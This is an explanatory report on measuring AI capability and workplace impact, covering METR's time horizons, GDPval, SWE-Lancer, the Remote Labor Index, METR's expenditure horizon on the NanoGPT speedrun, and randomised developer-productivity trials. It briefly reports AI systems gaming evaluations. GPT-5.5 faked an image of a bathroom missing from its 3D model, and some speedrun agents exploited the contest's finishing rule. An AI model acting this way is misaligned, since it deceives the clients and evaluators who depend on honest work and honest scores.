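By METR's own formula, when a model's horizon doubles, the amount of work AI can take over less than doubles. Suppose a job consists of equal numbers of 1-hour, 4-hour and 16-hour tasks, all similar to METR's, and the curve has a slope of 0.6.

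| Task length | Success with a 4-hour horizon | Success with an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 35% |
| Average over all tasks | 50% | 62% |
| Average weighted by human hours | 31% | 43% |

Doubling the horizon raises both averages by about 12 percentage points. In a job of five-minute tasks, the success rate would rise only from 97% to 98%. The effect of a doubling therefore depends on how long the job's tasks are, which the horizon doesn't measure.

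Even these percentages overstate the saving in labour, because people have to find and repair the failures. Kwa expects that a model with a longer horizon will fail in more complicated ways. Suppose a project needs eight human interventions of 30 minutes each, or four hours in all. If a better model halves the number of interventions but each takes 50 minutes, people still spend three hours and 20 minutes on them, only a sixth less than before.

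To use a time horizon to estimate how much AI speeds up people's work, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing the remaining work themselves. Those times may vary with the task and the model. Kwa suggests measuring them from screen recordings or the logs of coding tools. METR's horizon tests can't provide this data, because people and AI systems do the tasks separately.

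Doubling the horizon also does not double the underlying ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way degrees Celsius do, and the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found is one example.

If a model's time horizon doubles and the slope of its success curve stays the same, its expected success rate rises for tasks of every length, with the largest gains for tasks near the horizon. Studies of people using AI are needed to show whether those gains save much labour.

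### Months-long projects

The last claim is that AI will be able to carry out months-long projects once METR's trend line, extended forward, reaches a horizon of months. Supporting this claim requires an accurate trend, a reason to expect the trend to continue, and test tasks that resemble such projects.

#### How reliable the trend is

Witkin doubts the trend because of the people METR timed. The HCAST researchers recruited 140 engineers, mainly through the professional networks of METR employees, and collected 563 attempts. For the original horizons, METR used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that such a small group from one social network cannot represent software engineers in general. He adds that hourly pay rewarded people for working slowly.

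The pay scheme also rewarded speed. In Witkin's account, people who succeeded at a task earned a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task. The fastest person earned a further bonus at the full rate. For someone on $80 an hour, with a task that takes four hours on average, working an extra hour brings in $80 but puts a $320 speed bonus at risk. The net effect of these incentives is unclear.

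Witkin's objection to the sample is a good reason to distrust exact horizons. It affects the trend line less, because an error that affects every task equally leaves the doubling time unchanged. Kwa adds that task lengths span roughly a factor of 10,000, so even an error that varied with length would not change the doubling time much.

A later reanalysis supports this reply. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in human times to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The author is pseudonymous and used AI to write nearly all of the code, but has published it for others to check.

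If METR's strongest engineers tended to do the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Recent models' measured horizons would then be too low, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. This possible bias has not been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test it. Kwa mentions a related concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

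Contamination could distort the trend too. Witkin notes that about 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST set have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR used, and 11 of those 35 had public solutions. METR checked its results without the tasks it had published, but this only partly addresses the problem, because a task that METR keeps private may still have a solution elsewhere on the internet.

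Short stretches of the trend are much less reliable than the whole. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Opus 4.6's estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

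#### How far the trend can be extended

Kwa still supports the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the original straight-line forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. More recent data give earlier dates, but those dates vary widely. The table starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and combines two estimates of its horizon with two of METR's doubling times.

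| Opus 4.6's horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | April 2027 | October 2028 |

All four dates assume steady exponential growth, yet the earliest and latest are 21 months apart. That assumption may be wrong. Marcus compares it to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doubling until it leaves for college. He suggests that shortages of energy or chips could slow progress, or that current methods may work less well on problems whose answers can't be formally checked.

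Growth could also become faster than exponential. Kwa finds some merit in the argument that an AI with fully general ability would have an infinite horizon, in which case doublings must eventually come more quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, where r is less than 1. The horizon then becomes infinite after this many months:

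T/(1 − r)

With a first doubling of six months, this takes five years if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and ten years if each is 5% shorter. There is little data on which value of r is right, or whether doublings are getting shorter at all. Kwa says that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing a similar assumption moves the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

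Evidence about what causes progress would help predict its pace. On 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years and that AI models themselves were mostly responsible. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that the finding is based on scores from well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends on whether companies can keep increasing those inputs, but if AI is the main cause, progress could speed itself up.

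This uncertainty matters less over short periods. The METR staff member who described Opus 4.6's results argues that after ten more months of rapid progress, it is no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Going from 12 hours to 24 takes one doubling. Reaching a three-month project of about 500 working hours takes more than five, and any error in the assumed pace accumulates with each doubling.

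#### Whether longer tasks resemble longer projects

Even a correct forecast of the horizon may be weak evidence of how an AI would perform on months-long projects. METR's original tasks are self-contained, while most human work of that length involves other people. A researcher on a three-month project talks to colleagues and may change the goal after early results. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets normal feedback from a manager, or do that person's job completely independently. He says the question has no right answer because METR has no tasks that involve repeated interaction with a human.

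METR's update of 20 November 2026 addresses some of these gaps. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover public models and abilities that could speed up AI research. In the rest of the title, they describe these abilities as also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which draws on a report by MIT Technology Review, they added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

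In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

As with any failed test, different instructions or more attempts might have produced a useful design. The failure is also more surprising if the models made many designs, or if METR would often find a human researcher's design useful. The result on philosophical arguments includes a comparison with humans, but these arguments have no agreed answers, so the size of the gap may depend on whose judgements METR used as the standard.

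Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, told reporters that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The results are early evidence that a months-long horizon on coding tasks does not necessarily mean a model can run a months-long research project. Such a project involves a lot of programming, where models are improving quickly, but it also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and whether their results mean anything.

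## Tests built from paid work

METR's tasks come mostly from software, and a program scores them. Other evaluators have built tests from paid work in many occupations and ask people to judge the results. These tests are easier to relate to a job, but their scores still depend on which work the evaluators chose and what they counted as success.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's test of office and professional work. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on frequent and important tasks. They used GPT-4o to classify every task listed for an occupation in O*NET, a US Department of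 Labor database. Workers in the 44 selected occupations, which include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses and concierges, together earn $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Reviewers checked each task about five times, partly to make sure another professional in the occupation could complete it from the information given. Half of the tasks take a professional four hours or less, but a few take weeks, which raises the average to seven hours or more.

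OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the main results come from these. Each model attempted each task three times. For each attempt, three experts from the occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

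The main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's. At the launch in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Both companies have since released several newer models, so these scores are out of date.

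If graders call some comparisons ties, a model as good as a professional would have a win-or-tie rate above 50%. For example, if they called 10% of comparisons between two equally good lawyers a tie, each lawyer would win 45% and have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. The rate also has sampling error. With 220 tasks, a 95% confidence interval around 47.6% could run from about 41% to 54%. The interval is far wider for a single occupation, because a claim that a model matches accountants, for example, would rest on five tasks.

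### How far the graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues record a grader's verdict as 1 if the AI's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts on the same work is:

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Pairs of human experts agreed 71% of the time on average. Two graders who ignored the work and each picked the AI at random 39% of the time would agree 52% of the time, so 71% is moderate agreement. Some disagreement is natural because the experts also consider style and format. Averaging over many comparisons reduces the effect of these disagreements on a model's overall score, but one expert's verdict on one document is weak evidence.

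OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other. Its errors were not all random, since it agreed with experts less often on work by strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts. Anyone comparing a newer GDPval score with the 47.6% should therefore check that human experts graded both on the same tasks.

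Results also depend on the set-up. Claude ran in Anthropic's app, where it could create files, while OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them raised its win rate by five percentage points.

### Why half the comparisons are not half the job

Each GDPval task gives the model everything it needs and lets it answer only once. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that a real lawyer might have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right response, and might then revise it after feedback. The test leaves out both steps. It also excludes tasks that require physical work, communication with other people, proprietary software, or a lot of unwritten knowledge. For example, it can include the care plans a registered nurse writes, but not the hands-on care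 of patients.

In an experiment on an earlier version of the public tasks, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is direct evidence that the complete instructions make the tasks easier than much ordinary work.

Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them on self-contained documents like those in GDPval, and the other 30 on meetings, clients' questions and tracking down missing records. A win-or-tie rate of 50% applies only to the 10 hours. The documents on which the model wins or ties probably take up less than half of that time, because models won more often on short tasks than on long ones. Nobody knows in advance which of the model's documents will be good, so someone has to check them all.

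The range of tasks is also narrow. The 220 public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count, or 14%. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks for Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to go together with greater usefulness, but they conclude that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. (Whether such benchmarks measure an ability of their own is a separate question, on which Zhu's results were mixed.)

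### What checking the work costs

OpenAI's launch post says that models can complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, and adds that these figures leave out human oversight. The paper estimates what happens when an expert has to check the result. The expert gives the task to the model, reviews the output and, if it isn't good enough, does the task by hand. The expected time is:

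M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's working time, R is the time an expert needs to review the result, H is the time an expert needs to do the task, and w is the chance that the expert accepts the model's work. Take a seven-hour task with a two-hour review and a 50% chance of acceptance. If the model needs only minutes, M is close to zero and the expected time is:

2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 hours

The saving is about a fifth. A faster model would hardly increase it, because the AI's part is already almost instant and people account for nearly all the remaining time. Even if the expert accepted everything, the review would still take two hours. The AI saves time only if wH is greater than M + R, which in this example requires an acceptance rate above 29%.

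For the real tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues used averages of 404 minutes for H and 109 minutes for R, and each model's win rate for w.

| Model | Win rate | Speed without review | Speed with review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times an expert's | 0.87 times an expert's |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

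GPT-4o was the fastest model, but it would have slowed experts down because they had to redo so much of its work. These are predictions from test results, not savings measured at any firm.

Letting the model try again after a failure can save time. In the seven-hour example, allowing a second attempt cuts the expected time from 5.5 hours to 4.75 if each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. But if the model always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, the average rises to 6.5 hours, because the expert reviews two failed attempts at each task in the second half and still has to do it by hand.

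The result also depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. The researchers had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the second expert preferred the AI's work. Most of the rest were "acceptable but subpar". If the other 71% of the losing work was usable, then roughly 82% of all GPT-5's work was usable, not 39%. With w at 82%, the expected time drops from six hours to about three. An employer who needs a passable draft can expect to save much more time than one who needs the standard of an experienced professional.

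The formula treats rejected work as worthless, although experts can often repair a draft faster than they can start again. It also ignores the time managers spend reviewing people's work and assumes that reviewers catch every error. About 3% of the rated GPT-5 failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. By the paper's estimates, using GPT-5 would save about $55 on an average task that costs $361. An unnoticed error costing $5,500 in one of every 100 tasks would cancel that saving.

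The review time is also uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues took it from their graders, who had a professional's version of the same work to compare with. An expert on the job wouldn't have that version and might need longer to notice that something was missing.

### Measuring success in money

SWE-Lancer, an earlier OpenAI benchmark, tests whether models could earn $1 million from freelance software jobs, each priced at what the client actually paid. Earnings are easy to understand, but they combine how many jobs a model completes with how much those jobs pay. A model that completes one $9,000 job and fails nine $100 jobs earns 91% of the money while completing 10% of the jobs.

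METR pointed out that models' success on SWE-Lancer did not correlate with price, so the expensive jobs were not reliably harder for them. A job may pay more because it is urgent or because few people have the skill it requires, and neither makes the work harder for an AI system. High earnings on SWE-Lancer therefore support a claim about the value of the jobs a model completed, but not a claim that it can handle difficult ones.

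### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter rule to a wider range of work. The benchmark, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. Most came from Upwork freelancers, who sold the researchers past projects with the brief, input files and finished work. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200.

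Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of the AI's work that passes. The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project, but work could satisfy the items and still look unprofessional. Unlike GDPval's graders, these evaluators know which version is the freelancer's.

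GPT-5's results on paid work depended heavily on the test. It had a win rate of 39% on GDPval, but Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists it at 1.7%. RLI's freelance projects are longer than GDPval's tasks and involve more design, video and 3D modelling, and its evaluators worked to a different standard. The two scores can't show how much each difference matters, but either score alone would be a poor summary of how well GPT-5 did paid work.

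The best score at launch in October 2025 was 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, gives the leaderboard of 10 November:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
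| Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% |

Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 35% to 48%. Opus 5.5 and Astra are only one project apart, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other.

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% since launch may come from better set-ups. At first, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July tests allowed up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The agents could also operate professional design programs, and a separate critic agent reviewed their work and sent it back for changes. The rise is good evidence that the best available systems improved, but the evaluators would have to run an old model in the new set-up to find out how much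 of it came from the models.

The number of projects can differ between reports. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article from early July, gives Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the remaining projects.

#### What the automation rate covers

The 41.3% rate applies only to the projects tested, not to remote work as a whole. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The researchers left out work that involves talking to clients, work whose results take months to appear, and work that was hard to display on their evaluation website, such as back-end programming. The remaining projects are ones that a client can describe in a single brief and judge from the finished files.

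The automation rate doesn't include the cost of failures either. If Fable 5 spent an average of $75 per project in July, half of its limit, then at a success rate of 15.8%, each accepted project would have cost about $475 in AI spending, not including the cost of checking the work. That is more than twice the median price of a project, though less than the average price of $633. The benchmark's own measure of cost savings excludes failures because it is calculated as if the client used AI only where it succeeds, which a client can't know beforehand.

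The Center for AI Safety says that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, this is a forecast, and a percentage can't keep doubling. One more doubling would take the score to 83%, and the next would pass 100%. The remaining projects may also be harder. Agents do best on sound, images, reports and data collection, and worst on projects with many files that have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

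#### Human judges and human times

Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed on 94.4% of verdicts (the figure for GDPval is 71%). But nearly all the work was failing when the benchmark launched, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on work that is close to acceptable. This matters more now that the best model passes 41% of projects.

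Replacing the human evaluators with AI has not worked so far. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its average matched the human verdicts on four older systems. But it accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was missing from its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems are still weak at using the software that requires. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, so its results can support claims about how models compare, but not claims about their success rates.

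The Center for AI Safety had human times for every project and tried to fit a time-horizon curve like METR's, but success did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down music from a recording, and finished in minutes some digital art that took people a long time. On GDPval, by contrast, longer tasks had lower win rates. Human time is therefore a useful guide to difficulty for only some kinds of work, and evaluators have to check whether it applies to their tasks before they calculate a horizon.

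### How much improvement a budget buys

All of these tests grade finished work as a success or failure, or as better or worse. But some work has no natural finishing point. An engineer can always try to make a program a little faster, and the practical question is how much improvement a given amount of money buys. For such problems, METR (2026) proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more with a smaller budget, and the human achieves more with a larger one.

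The idea relies on a common pattern in which agents find easy gains cheaply and then stop improving, while people keep making progress. An agent that never fell behind would have no expenditure horizon.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. To estimate what progress costs, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken about 140 hours and reduced the training time by 9.8% in total. METR combined the interviews with an AI model's estimates for the other improvements and estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

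Six AI models then worked on a March 2026 version of the program, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and computing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured the training times again, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. Human contributors had put in work worth about $250,000 since the contest began, so METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the contest's progress.

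These dollar figures depend strongly on the estimated cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest cost the two models swap places. METR considers the human estimate highly uncertain. The estimate omits most of the time that contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, and the research they borrowed from, so the true cost may well be higher. The claim that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements is much better supported than any amount in the table, because METR ran the promising solutions at least 40 times to confirm them.

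The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to include, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data and described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes exploited the contest's exact rule for finishing, for example by stopping training the first time it reached the target.

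An expenditure horizon also differs from the amount an agent saves. Suppose an agent produces a 1% speedup for $500 but needs $3,250 to reach 1.3%, while human work costs $2,500 for each 1%. The agent's horizon is $3,250, because people could also reach 1.3% for that amount. Spending all of it on the agent saves nothing, whereas spending $500 on the agent and $750 on people for the remaining 0.3% saves $2,000.

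The result covers one problem and models that are no longer the newest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. METR also does not know whether the companies had trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are on new problems. The agents worked alone, while most researchers use AI as an assistant. A person who knows when to rely on the agent might achieve more than either could separately, but METR says measuring this would ideally take an experiment comparing people working with and without AI.

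## Randomised trials of people working with AI

In the experiment METR has in mind, researchers randomly decide who works with AI, or on which tasks, and then compare the results. The comparison estimates uplift, the change in people's results caused by access to AI. This estimate includes the time people spend writing instructions, checking the AI's work and fixing its mistakes, which the GDPval researchers could only estimate with a formula. It is an average for the specific people, tasks, tools and months in the experiment.

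### What random assignment can and cannot do

AI's effect on a single task is the difference between two times:

effect on task i = Tᵢ(with AI) − Tᵢ(without AI)

Researchers cannot measure the same person's performance on the same task both with and without AI, because someone who has done the task once already knows the solution. They therefore estimate the average effect of AI by comparing tasks done with it to other tasks done without it. This comparison is fair only if the two groups of tasks were alike to begin with.

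Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take one hour each and ten that take three, whether or not she uses AI. She uses AI for the short ones because she expects it to handle them. Her tasks then average one hour with AI and three hours without, as if AI had cut her working time by two thirds. If she instead flips a coin to decide when to use AI, both groups will contain a mix of short and long tasks, and both averages will be near two hours. Random assignment also tends to balance differences that nobody thought to record. Some imbalance will remain by chance, and the confidence interval allows for it.

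Random assignment supports the claim that AI caused the difference within the trial. It doesn't show that a trial with other people or a newer model would have the same result, because it doesn't determine which participants, tasks or AI model the trial includes.

Researchers can randomise either people or tasks. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-month experiment in which half of 7,137 knowledge workers received an AI tool. Randomising people gives them time to change their habits, but it needs many participants because some people work much faster than others. Randomising tasks compares each person's work with and without AI, so a much smaller group can be enough.

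### METR's trial of experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code.

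Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests from their own project, splitting up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. Setting the tasks before the coin flip prevented AI use from affecting how developers divided their work. Earlier trials had counted lines of code or completed tasks, which developers can increase without getting more done, for example by splitting one task into two after they start using AI.

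The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, when these models were among the best. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes they made after another developer reviewed the code.

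To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this formula:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random error. Including F accounts for some tasks being longer than others. On average, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, calculated as e^β − 1. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39%.

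The plain ratio of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues explain that the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Those tasks were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The 19% figure corrects for this difference.

The interval also treats the 246 tasks as independent, although they come from only 16 people. An interval meant to cover experienced developers in general would have to be wider.

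### Perceived and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to save time, and afterwards they still thought it had. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table shows the answers as the number of minutes a task would take with AI if it takes 100 minutes without it.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI allowed |
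|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times in both groups, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and experience with the tools during the trial hardly corrected this error.

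This is a good reason to be cautious about surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. For the value of their work, the median was 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR phrased the question.

AI can increase the value of people's work less than their speed, because it changes what they choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends one hour using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken her ten hours without it. She worked ten times as fast, but without AI she would have skipped the dashboard, and her project would have lost little.

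METR doubts the largest reported gains. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

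However, subtracting 40 percentage points from every survey answer would be wrong. METR knows of only one study that compared perceived and measured gains for the same people, its own trial of 16 developers using early-2025 tools. The trial shows that sincere, experienced users can be wrong even about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't measure how wrong other users are.

### Why AI slowed them down

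Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other nine.

The five likely causes of the slowdown are related. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew how to do. The projects were large and complex, and they depended on unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line of code had to stay to support old data. The AI was unreliable in these conditions, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Because they believed AI was saving them time, they had little reason to stop using it.

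Forbidden AI use, misreported times and unfinished tasks do not explain the slowdown. Developers used AI in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where METR had forbidden it. Times taken from the screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks. Developers who finished every assigned task still had a slowdown of 21%.

Inexperience with Cursor is harder to rule out. Only 44% of the developers had used it before. Those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. But the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. In a reply on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, one of the study's authors accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial provides little evidence about them. The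 author adds that heavy users of AI may become worse at programming without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if it had not made them any faster.

AI may also have made the work easier without making it quicker. Some developers said the work took less effort with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. The evidence for each explanation is weak because METR had too few tasks to compare subgroups reliably.

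#### A participant's account

Domenic Denicola is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project that recreates much of a web browser in about a million lines of code. He completed 19 tasks on weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI allowed.

He had expected the AI to be good at writing large numbers of similar tests, but its tests did not match the style of the existing ones, and he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his instructions. With a good prompt, it would write three or four correct tests in a row and then make a bizarre mistake. Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that does not exist in the web standard he was implementing, with an invented value. One batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes, against his estimate of one hour.

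Denicola doesn't treat such cases as the explanation, since he also misjudged tasks without AI, including a repair that took six minutes instead of the twenty he expected. He enjoyed some repetitive tasks more with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a game, but he doesn't think this made him faster. He also doubts that inexperience was a major cause, because he found Cursor's agent easy to learn.

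His account helps to explain how slow work can feel fast, and it also shows how dated the trial's set-up is. Denicola worked with the AI on one task at a time. He now thinks it is better to write detailed instructions, run several agents in parallel and review the work of one while the others continue, a method the trial did not test.

### The follow-up trial and the people who refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Together they completed more than 800 tasks. METR used the same design but cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

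| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, noticed posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, and its interval includes a slowdown. Treating it as proof also ignores METR's main message that the data are an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

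The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have been barred from using it on a randomly chosen half of their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. This produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks measured differ systematically from those the claim is about.

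Suppose AI saves eight developers 10% of their time and saves two others 50%. The average saving is:

(8 × 10% + 2 × 50%)/10 = 18%

If the two developers who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, the researchers measure only the other eight and find a saving of 10%. Assigning tasks at random doesn't prevent this, because the two developers drop out before any tasks are assigned.

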